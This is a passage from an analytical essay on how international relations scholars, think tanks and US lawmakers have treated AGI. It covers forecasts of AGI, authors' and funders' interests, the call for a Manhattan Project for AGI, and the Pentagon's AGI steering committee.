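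The example also supports the opposite view. Germany's gamble knocked France, a great power, out of the war in six weeks, so a government might reasonably fear a rival that was much better at finding such opportunities. But France had no nuclear weapons, and Weisiger agrees with Fearon that these would still protect a country's most important interests.

AGI would also act faster than people, but Weisiger expects opponents to adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and nets. Any system that gave one army a large advantage would become the other's main target, so the army using it would need a constant supply of replacements. Winning battles may also not be enough, since the United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish the governments it wanted. Weisiger concludes that being first to AGI would bring a fairly small advantage,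 and that AGI would be destabilizing only if leaders believed otherwise.

In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations draws on the history of arms control and expects weak international controls on AGI. She classes AGI as an information technology, like the internet or radio, which does physical damage only through other equipment. Governments have signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but have agreed on little more than voluntary measures against cyberattacks and have never restricted automation.

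Her forecast is plausible, but her categories do not explain it very well. She counts autonomous weapons as a physical technology, yet the only agreement she lists for them is a political declaration. Radio is an information technology, and the International Telecommunication Union's rules on frequencies are a binding treaty. Governments probably agreed to them because interference between stations harms everyone and is easy to notice. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether outsiders can see what a country is doing without learning its secrets, and that question fits these cases better.

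### Lindsay's forecast

Jon Lindsay of the Georgia Institute of Technology puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", rejecting a premise that the other authors accept or set aside. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every area of thought, a stricter test than most of the other authors use.

AI researchers gave much higher odds, even on a similarly strict definition. In the 2023 survey, they put the chance at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for even odds was 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Such surveys are a rough guide, because the answers change with the wording of the question. There is also some evidence that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked.

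AI's record since then is a better test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at only 30 percent, and another quarter put it at 81 percent. In September 2026, ten months after Lindsay's essay, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the problem about the equations of fluid flow.

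This does not refute Lindsay, who expected AI to beat people at many particular tasks, as it already did at chess. But a chess program only plays chess, while the leading models can do mathematics, write software and draft a legal brief. Nobody yet knows whether one of them will exceed people at everything by 2041. "Approximately zero" is far too confident after a year in which AI passed a milestone that many experts had thought unlikely before 2040.

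Lindsay's main reason is that deciding what a war is for, and whether it is worth fighting, remains a human job. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn". That may be true, but a system can be dangerous without caring about anything. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI systems can pursue complex strategies whether or not they have conscious experience.

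He is more persuasive about who benefits from talk of AGI. AI companies need investors, and some of the safety rules they support would make life harder for smaller competitors. Arms manufacturers can sell more if the Pentagon fears that China will build superintelligence first. These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false. Many of the experts who have warned that AI could cause human extinction have no ties to the industry.

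Lindsay also says that Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, contradicts itself by claiming both that AI will determine the world's order and that it is destabilizing. Those claims can both be true, since a technology could cause great disorder before one country became dominant. He makes a stronger point when he says that nobody has time to check all the assumptions behind stories about AGI, and he admits that his own short essay can't do it either. A long refereed article would be a better place to try.

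He worries more about an AI bubble, and thinks a crash could harm global security more than superintelligence could. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but so far this has not caused a global financial crisis.

### What the invitations made possible

The invited authors could guess openly. Fearon writes "my guess would be" about some of the most important questions in his paper. When an imaginary opponent suggests that AGI might brainwash a country's leaders, he answers, "Okay, not sure what could be done in that case." Journal articles rarely contain sentences like these, but when there are no data, an honest guess from someone who has studied war for decades is worth having. Lindsay is ruder than any journal would allow, and calls much of the discussion "bullshit", meaning speech made without regard for whether it is true.

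These scholars seem more willing to reason about AGI than to forecast it. Weisiger declines to judge how likely it is. Fearon defines AGI so broadly that it includes today's models, and Vaynman and Volpe say that their argument applies to current AI as well. This protects them from being wrong if AGI never comes, but makes it harder to see what they think would be new about AGI.

These scholars also rely mostly on established theory, such as Jervis on the security dilemma and Thomas Schelling on nuclear threats. That may be another reason they did not write full journal articles, which usually need a new theory or new evidence. Applying an old theory to AGI, which doesn't exist, may offer neither. Vaynman and Volpe sensibly published their general theory in a refereed journal and its application to AGI in a commissioned volume.

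Fearon, Weisiger, and Vaynman and Volpe all doubt that the first country with AGI would gain a decisive advantage. This view might be common among people who study war, but these few authors are not a representative sample of the discipline, because the organizers chose whom to invite and scholars who thought AGI too silly to discuss could have declined.

### Surveys of the discipline

A web search in December 2026 found no survey of what IR scholars in general think about AGI. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project regularly polls IR scholars at American colleges and universities. In spring 2025 it contacted 5,332 of them and 726 replied (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, *Snap Poll 22 Report*, 2025). The poll covered tariffs, foreign aid, Taiwan and the chance of war with China over the next decade, but not AI. TRIP's next two polls were about Iran (*Snap Poll 23 Report*,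 2025; *Snap Poll 24 Report*, 2026).

Other surveys come close. Jones, Lynch and Telhami asked scholars of the Middle East about AI, but mainly about its use in the classroom. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology that asked about the danger of losing control of advanced AI, but the respondents work in national security and policymaking.

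From April to June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations ran the closest thing to a survey of the discipline. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses from the Council's members and partner institutes. Of the 232 people who described their work, about 65 (28 percent) were mainly in international relations or security studies, and some of those were probably not academics. The Council says its respondents are not a representative sample.

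The survey asked about whatever AI is most advanced in 2035. More than 80 percent of respondents expected weak or fragmented international governance. Forty-six percent expected only a few actors to be able to build the best systems, while 54 percent expected dozens. The number matters for Vaynman and Volpe's argument because a cartel is much easier to run with a few members than with dozens.

On a scale of one to five, 73 percent of the respondents rated their familiarity with international relations or global governance at four or five, but only 39 percent did so for technical developments in AI. If IR scholars are similar, many of them may share Weisiger's reluctance to judge how likely AGI is. The published results include no question about whether or when AGI will arrive.

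## Authors, funders and readers in government

The AGI debate began outside the journals, perhaps because the authors had no career reason to want a refereed article, or because they were writing for officials who don't read journals. Public records of appointments, grants and citations can be used to test both explanations, though they seldom show why a particular author chose a particular outlet.

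### Thirteen authors and their posts

| Author and text | Main post at publication | Related interest |
|---|---|---|
| Bremmer, *The AI Power Paradox* | Head of a political risk consultancy | Sells advice about such risks |
| Suleyman, *The AI Power Paradox* | Chief executive of an AI company | The proposed rules would cover his company |
| Kissinger, *The Path to AI Arms Control* | Head of a consultancy; former secretary of state | Had co-written a book on AI with Eric Schmidt |
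| Allison, *The Path to AI Arms Control* | Harvard professor; former Pentagon official | None apparent |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Founder of an investment firm focused on AGI | Gains if AI companies grow |
| Hendrycks, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Director of the Center for AI Safety | Advises two AI companies |
| Schmidt, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chair of a think tank; former head of Google | Invests in AI and defense companies |
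| Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chief executive of Scale AI | Sells to AI laboratories and the Pentagon |
| Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* | Head of a nonprofit; former OpenAI researcher | Had publicly criticized OpenAI |
| Mitre, *Five Hard National Security Problems* | RAND vice president | RAND depends on contracts and grants |
| Kahl, *The Real AI Race* | Stanford scholar; former Pentagon official | Served under Biden, who restricted chip exports |
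| Horowitz, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* | University of Pennsylvania professor; former Pentagon official | His 2010 book stresses adoption over invention |
| Sullivan, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Harvard professor; former national security adviser | Helped design the export controls he discusses |

Only four of the thirteen authors worked mainly at universities, and all four had served in the Pentagon or the White House. A refereed article would not have helped Aschenbrenner's fund or Wang's company, and it would have added little to the reputations of Allison and Horowitz, who already had long publication records. The career explanation therefore fits the best-known texts.

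The careers of Schmidt and Sullivan don't explain why nobody else filled the gap in the refereed journals. An assistant professor of international relations needs refereed articles to get tenure and could have spent 2024 writing one about AGI. If careers were the whole explanation, junior scholars would have published such articles while the well-known authors wrote for magazines. Perhaps junior scholars thought the subject too risky, or perhaps referees rejected their papers.

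An author's job also reveals little about sincerity. Aschenbrenner gains if his readers buy shares in AI companies, so *Situational Awareness* could be read as advertising. But he would also lose some of his own money if his forecast were wrong, which is more than most forecasters risk. He may be promoting his investments, saying what he believes, or both.

### Who paid

In December 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics worried that a donor preoccupied with AI catastrophes was influencing federal policy through a think tank with a reputation for neutrality.

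RAND answers such worries by pointing to its conflict-of-interest rules and its promise to disclose who paid for its published research, as it does in a note to Mitre's Senate testimony. These policies make it harder for a donor to change a finding, but they do less to limit a donor's power to decide which subjects get studied. A think tank with $15 million for AI and biosecurity will produce more work on both.

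The testimony lists no funder. RAND does not count testimony as a research publication, so its promise of disclosure is weaker for the testimony senators received than for the reports behind it. The 2023 grants don't establish who paid for Mitre's work either, because they covered AI and biosecurity broadly and RAND did not launch its AGI initiative until the month of Politico's article.

Open Philanthropy also supported the Center for AI Safety, with roughly $9 million in general grants in 2022 and 2023. It therefore funded both the center whose director devised MAIM and the think tank whose researchers published one of the first critiques of it. Moskovitz's money also helped fund the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Lauren Kahn was working when she and Horowitz argued against chasing AGI. Researchers at these institutions disagreed about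 strategy, so the funding may have done more to establish advanced AI as a subject worth debating than to produce agreement.

The Federation of American Scientists is unusually clear about its funding. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the Federation's report on AGI and the event behind it, and the report credits one of its three background papers to an Institute employee. About 80 people attended the event in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. These disclosures show that the sponsor helped frame the discussion, but participants were free to disagree, and several doubted that a race to AGI was a good description of what China was doing.

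### The call for a Manhattan Project

The most prominent official document on AGI was the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. This was the first of ten recommendations it singled out from a total of 32, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. The Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

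It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner influenced the recommendation, which has no citation. The report came out five months after *Situational Awareness*, which had predicted a government AGI project. According to the Commission's chapter on the subject, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the research drew on a hearing in February 2024, consultations with experts, and open sources. The hearing took place before Aschenbrenner published, but the report was current to October, so the commissioners had plenty of time to read him.

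The recommendation's content is some evidence that the Commission did not borrow directly from Aschenbrenner. He wanted the government to protect the laboratories from Chinese spies and to gain enough of a lead to make AI safe, but the two specific actions the Commission listed under its AGI recommendation concern money and supplies. Someone working from *Situational Awareness* would probably have included security. The Manhattan Project is also the first comparison most Americans would think of for a huge secret research program, so Aschenbrenner and the Commission could easily have chosen it independently.

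The case for the program was thin. The chapter's key findings did not include any claim that China was trying to build AGI, and they put the United States ahead in both AI models and advanced chips. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. He was then advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. The Commission also defined AGI inconsistently. It described AGI as "as good as or better than" humans in every area of thought, but added that it would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equaled humans would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so the program's managers would have had no clear test for when they had finished.

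The commissioners continued to argue for the idea. Axios (2025) interviewed two of them about it in February 2025, when neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI companies much.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo

Eric Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, made a similar proposal in early 2025. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, called for several programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general. Building on a base would speed up permits and give the government its own access to AGI. The think tank argued that the country could afford several attempts because AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did.

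The memo doesn't cite the Commission or Aschenbrenner in its footnotes. For the claim that the next level of AGI would arrive that year, it cites a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a Foreign Policy article by Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the think tank. A forecast by an executive whose company needed investors became a premise in advice to the president. The memo gives no independent evidence for the date, though Altman may have been right, and he knew things about OpenAI's models that outsiders did not.

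The memo also proposed that the National Security Council prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries had turned into weapons against the United States. Schmidt became a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* soon afterward, so a shared source is plausible. But the memo is about hostile systems already in use, while MAIM is about stopping a rival's project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* also warned against a Manhattan Project for AI because China might respond with sabotage, so it is hard to treat the two documents as parts of a single campaign.

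### From a hearing to a Pentagon committee

Mike Rounds chaired the Senate subcommittee that heard from Mitre on 25 March 2025. Four months later, he introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. The department's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer would lead it. The committee would study how AI was developing, whether rivals were moving toward AGI, what AGI could do for the armed forces, and how to defend against it.

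This is the closest link between one of the published AGI arguments and an act of Congress, but it is circumstantial. Like most bills, this one cites no sources. The committee's tasks overlap with the advice in Mitre's video, where he urged the government to understand the technology, look for military uses and plan for surprises, but most defense officials would suggest much the same for any new technology. The committee's duties don't mention two of the more distinctive dangers in his testimony, terrorists with AI tutors and a race that leads to war.

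The definitions also suggest that the drafters didn't copy. Mitre defines AGI as having human-level or superhuman intelligence across "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks, the Commission across all of them, and Rounds across "most". A drafter working directly from either earlier text would probably have kept its wording.

| Document | Sources named for its claims about AGI | Similar text it does not cite |
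|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | None | *Situational Awareness* |
| Special Competitive Studies Project memo, early 2025 | Altman, Bajraktari, a paper on levels of AGI | Commission's recommendation |
| Mitre's testimony, March 2025 | His RAND paper, a magazine article, Horowitz's book, earlier testimony by Yoshua Bengio | None obvious |
| Rounds's bill, July 2025 | None | Mitre's testimony |
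| Senator Banks's letter, March 2026 | Unnamed "experts" | *Superintelligence Strategy* |

Rounds's bill went no further than the Armed Services Committee, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), but the annual defense bill included a version of it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the text that House and Senate negotiators agreed on in December. They renamed the panel the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and gave it responsibility for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI. The change was sensible because it let the committee start work without first deciding what AGI is. The negotiators also asked how commanders would remain able to override AI, which brought the text closer to Mitre's worry about losing control. The provision became law on 18 December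 2025.

The law gave the committee important members and few resources. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that it has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. It might meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, but by the end of June there was no public sign that it had. The Pentagon did not have to announce the committee, so it may have been meeting quietly.

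In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans for the committee. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reported that he wanted it to identify China's most influential people in AI and to investigate what sabotage of frontier models might look like. The interest in sabotage recalls MAIM, but anyone protecting an expensive and strategically important computer system would ask about sabotage. Banks also wrote that "many experts" expected AI to match or surpass people soon at various tasks, including AI research. He didn't name them, which makes it much harder to tell whose arguments had reached him.

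A staff member might also have heard about AGI from lobbyists, without ever opening *Situational Awareness* or a RAND report. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, lists the steering committee among its policy wins in the defense bill. It says it helped save a neighboring provision on assessing AI models, but does not explicitly claim credit for the committee.

Counting how often government documents use the term "superintelligence" would now greatly exaggerate the influence of Hendrycks and his co-authors. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence" (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By November the federal government was using the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’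 means for the Pentagon*, though some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate. A Pentagon document on super intelligence may therefore be about routine software, such as a tool for sorting invoices.

### Do officials read journals?

The official documents offer some evidence that journals don't reach the government directly. Mitre's notes include no journal articles. The footnotes on the first fifteen pages of the Commission's technology chapter cite the Congressional Research Service, think tanks and a Foreign Affairs essay. They also cite one academic journal, Translational Vision Science & Technology, for a definition of medical research. The first five notes in the Federation of American Scientists' report cite OpenAI, CNBC, a Substack newsletter, Politico and a post on X.

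But there were almost no refereed IR articles about AGI for officials to cite, so the notes can't show whether officials ignored the journals or looked and found nothing. A fairer test would use a subject that the journals had covered well. Mitre did cite an IR scholar, Horowitz, on whether new military technology favors its inventor or the country that adopts it best, but the source was a book from fifteen years earlier.

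Journal articles can also influence officials who never read them. In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published an article in International Security about "weaponized interdependence", the use of financial and technological networks to coerce other countries. Officials and journalists soon adopted the phrase. In 2025 Farrell and Newman returned to the subject in a Foreign Affairs cover essay. Other scholars could have similarly developed a theory about AGI in a journal and then explained it in a magazine. This would have taken years, but that would have been too slow only for scholars who expected AGI sooner.

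Journals cannot respond to government decisions as quickly as other outlets. The White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out its accord with six AI developers. By 8 October 2026, nine days after the accord was announced, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) was reporting advice for the force from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations. A manuscript submitted to International Security on the day of the announcement might not yet have gone to referees.

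Conversation may influence officials more than any publication does. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Farrell, 2025) quotes Graham Webster's reporting for WIRED, which drew on interviews with people who had served under Biden. According to Webster, some officials believed that AGI or a system able to improve itself could be close, and this was one reason for restricting China's access to chips. The first of those controls came in October 2022, before ChatGPT and all the texts in the table of authors. These texts cannot have given officials a belief they already held, though they may have strengthened it or spread it to others.

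### The charge that interested people built the race

Farrell thinks there is an "excellent case" that Eric Schmidt is the most influential American foreign policy thinker of the early twenty-first century. He says Schmidt did more than anyone to create a "New Washington Consensus", which holds that competition with China matters most, that AGI is close, that whoever reaches it first will probably win, and that control of chips gives America its advantage. Schmidt led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021, and then started his think tank.

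Farrell's evidence for the consensus first came from informal talks with people he knew in Washington, and Webster's interviews later supported part of it. They show that some officials held these beliefs but are weaker evidence that Schmidt was the cause, because officials also heard similar views from CSET, AI companies and one another.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, by James O'Sullivan, published in Noema in December 2025, makes a broader charge. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that predicting a catastrophe makes AI's builders look indispensable. He says these predictions also justify huge investments and light regulation, and draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under automated surveillance. He also blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, for funding this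 story and placing its supporters in government. He quotes Jason Matheny, who once headed a US intelligence research agency and has led RAND since 2022, on how effective altruists could "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors make a version of the charge in the title of an April 2026 paper, which describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the US-China "AI Race". Rendall and colleagues cite that paper when they write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", both of which would benefit Meta, the company he heads.

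The charge is convincing about companies, which gain when Washington treats their products as a matter of national survival. It is less convincing as a claim that companies and effective altruists share one interest, because many effective altruists want AI development to slow down, which would cost the companies money. At the event the Future of Life Institute paid for, speakers repeatedly expressed skepticism about a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would have sent public contracts to the laboratories. O'Sullivan himself accepts that the abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk.

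In the first half of 2025, Schmidt wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI as capable as the world's best scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade. A few months later, he and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that nobody knew how soon AGI would come and that the United States should worry more about using the AI it had. His investments probably changed less than his argument did. Someone looking for a financial motive could find one for either article, since an investor can profit from building better models and from selling existing ones.

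Even a proven motive would not show that an argument was wrong, so what Schmidt owned does not affect whether either article was right. Farrell took Schmidt's change of mind as a sign that the bet on AGI was failing, but AI has advanced quickly since then, and Schmidt's earlier forecast now looks better than his later doubts.

An author's interests matter most when readers cannot check a claim themselves. Anyone can check Aschenbrenner's arithmetic about computing power, so his fund is no reason to reject it. But readers must rely mostly on the author's honesty and judgment when assessing his rumors about chip orders or Altman's prediction in the memo to the president. Disclosure and a second source with nothing to gain are most useful for such claims.
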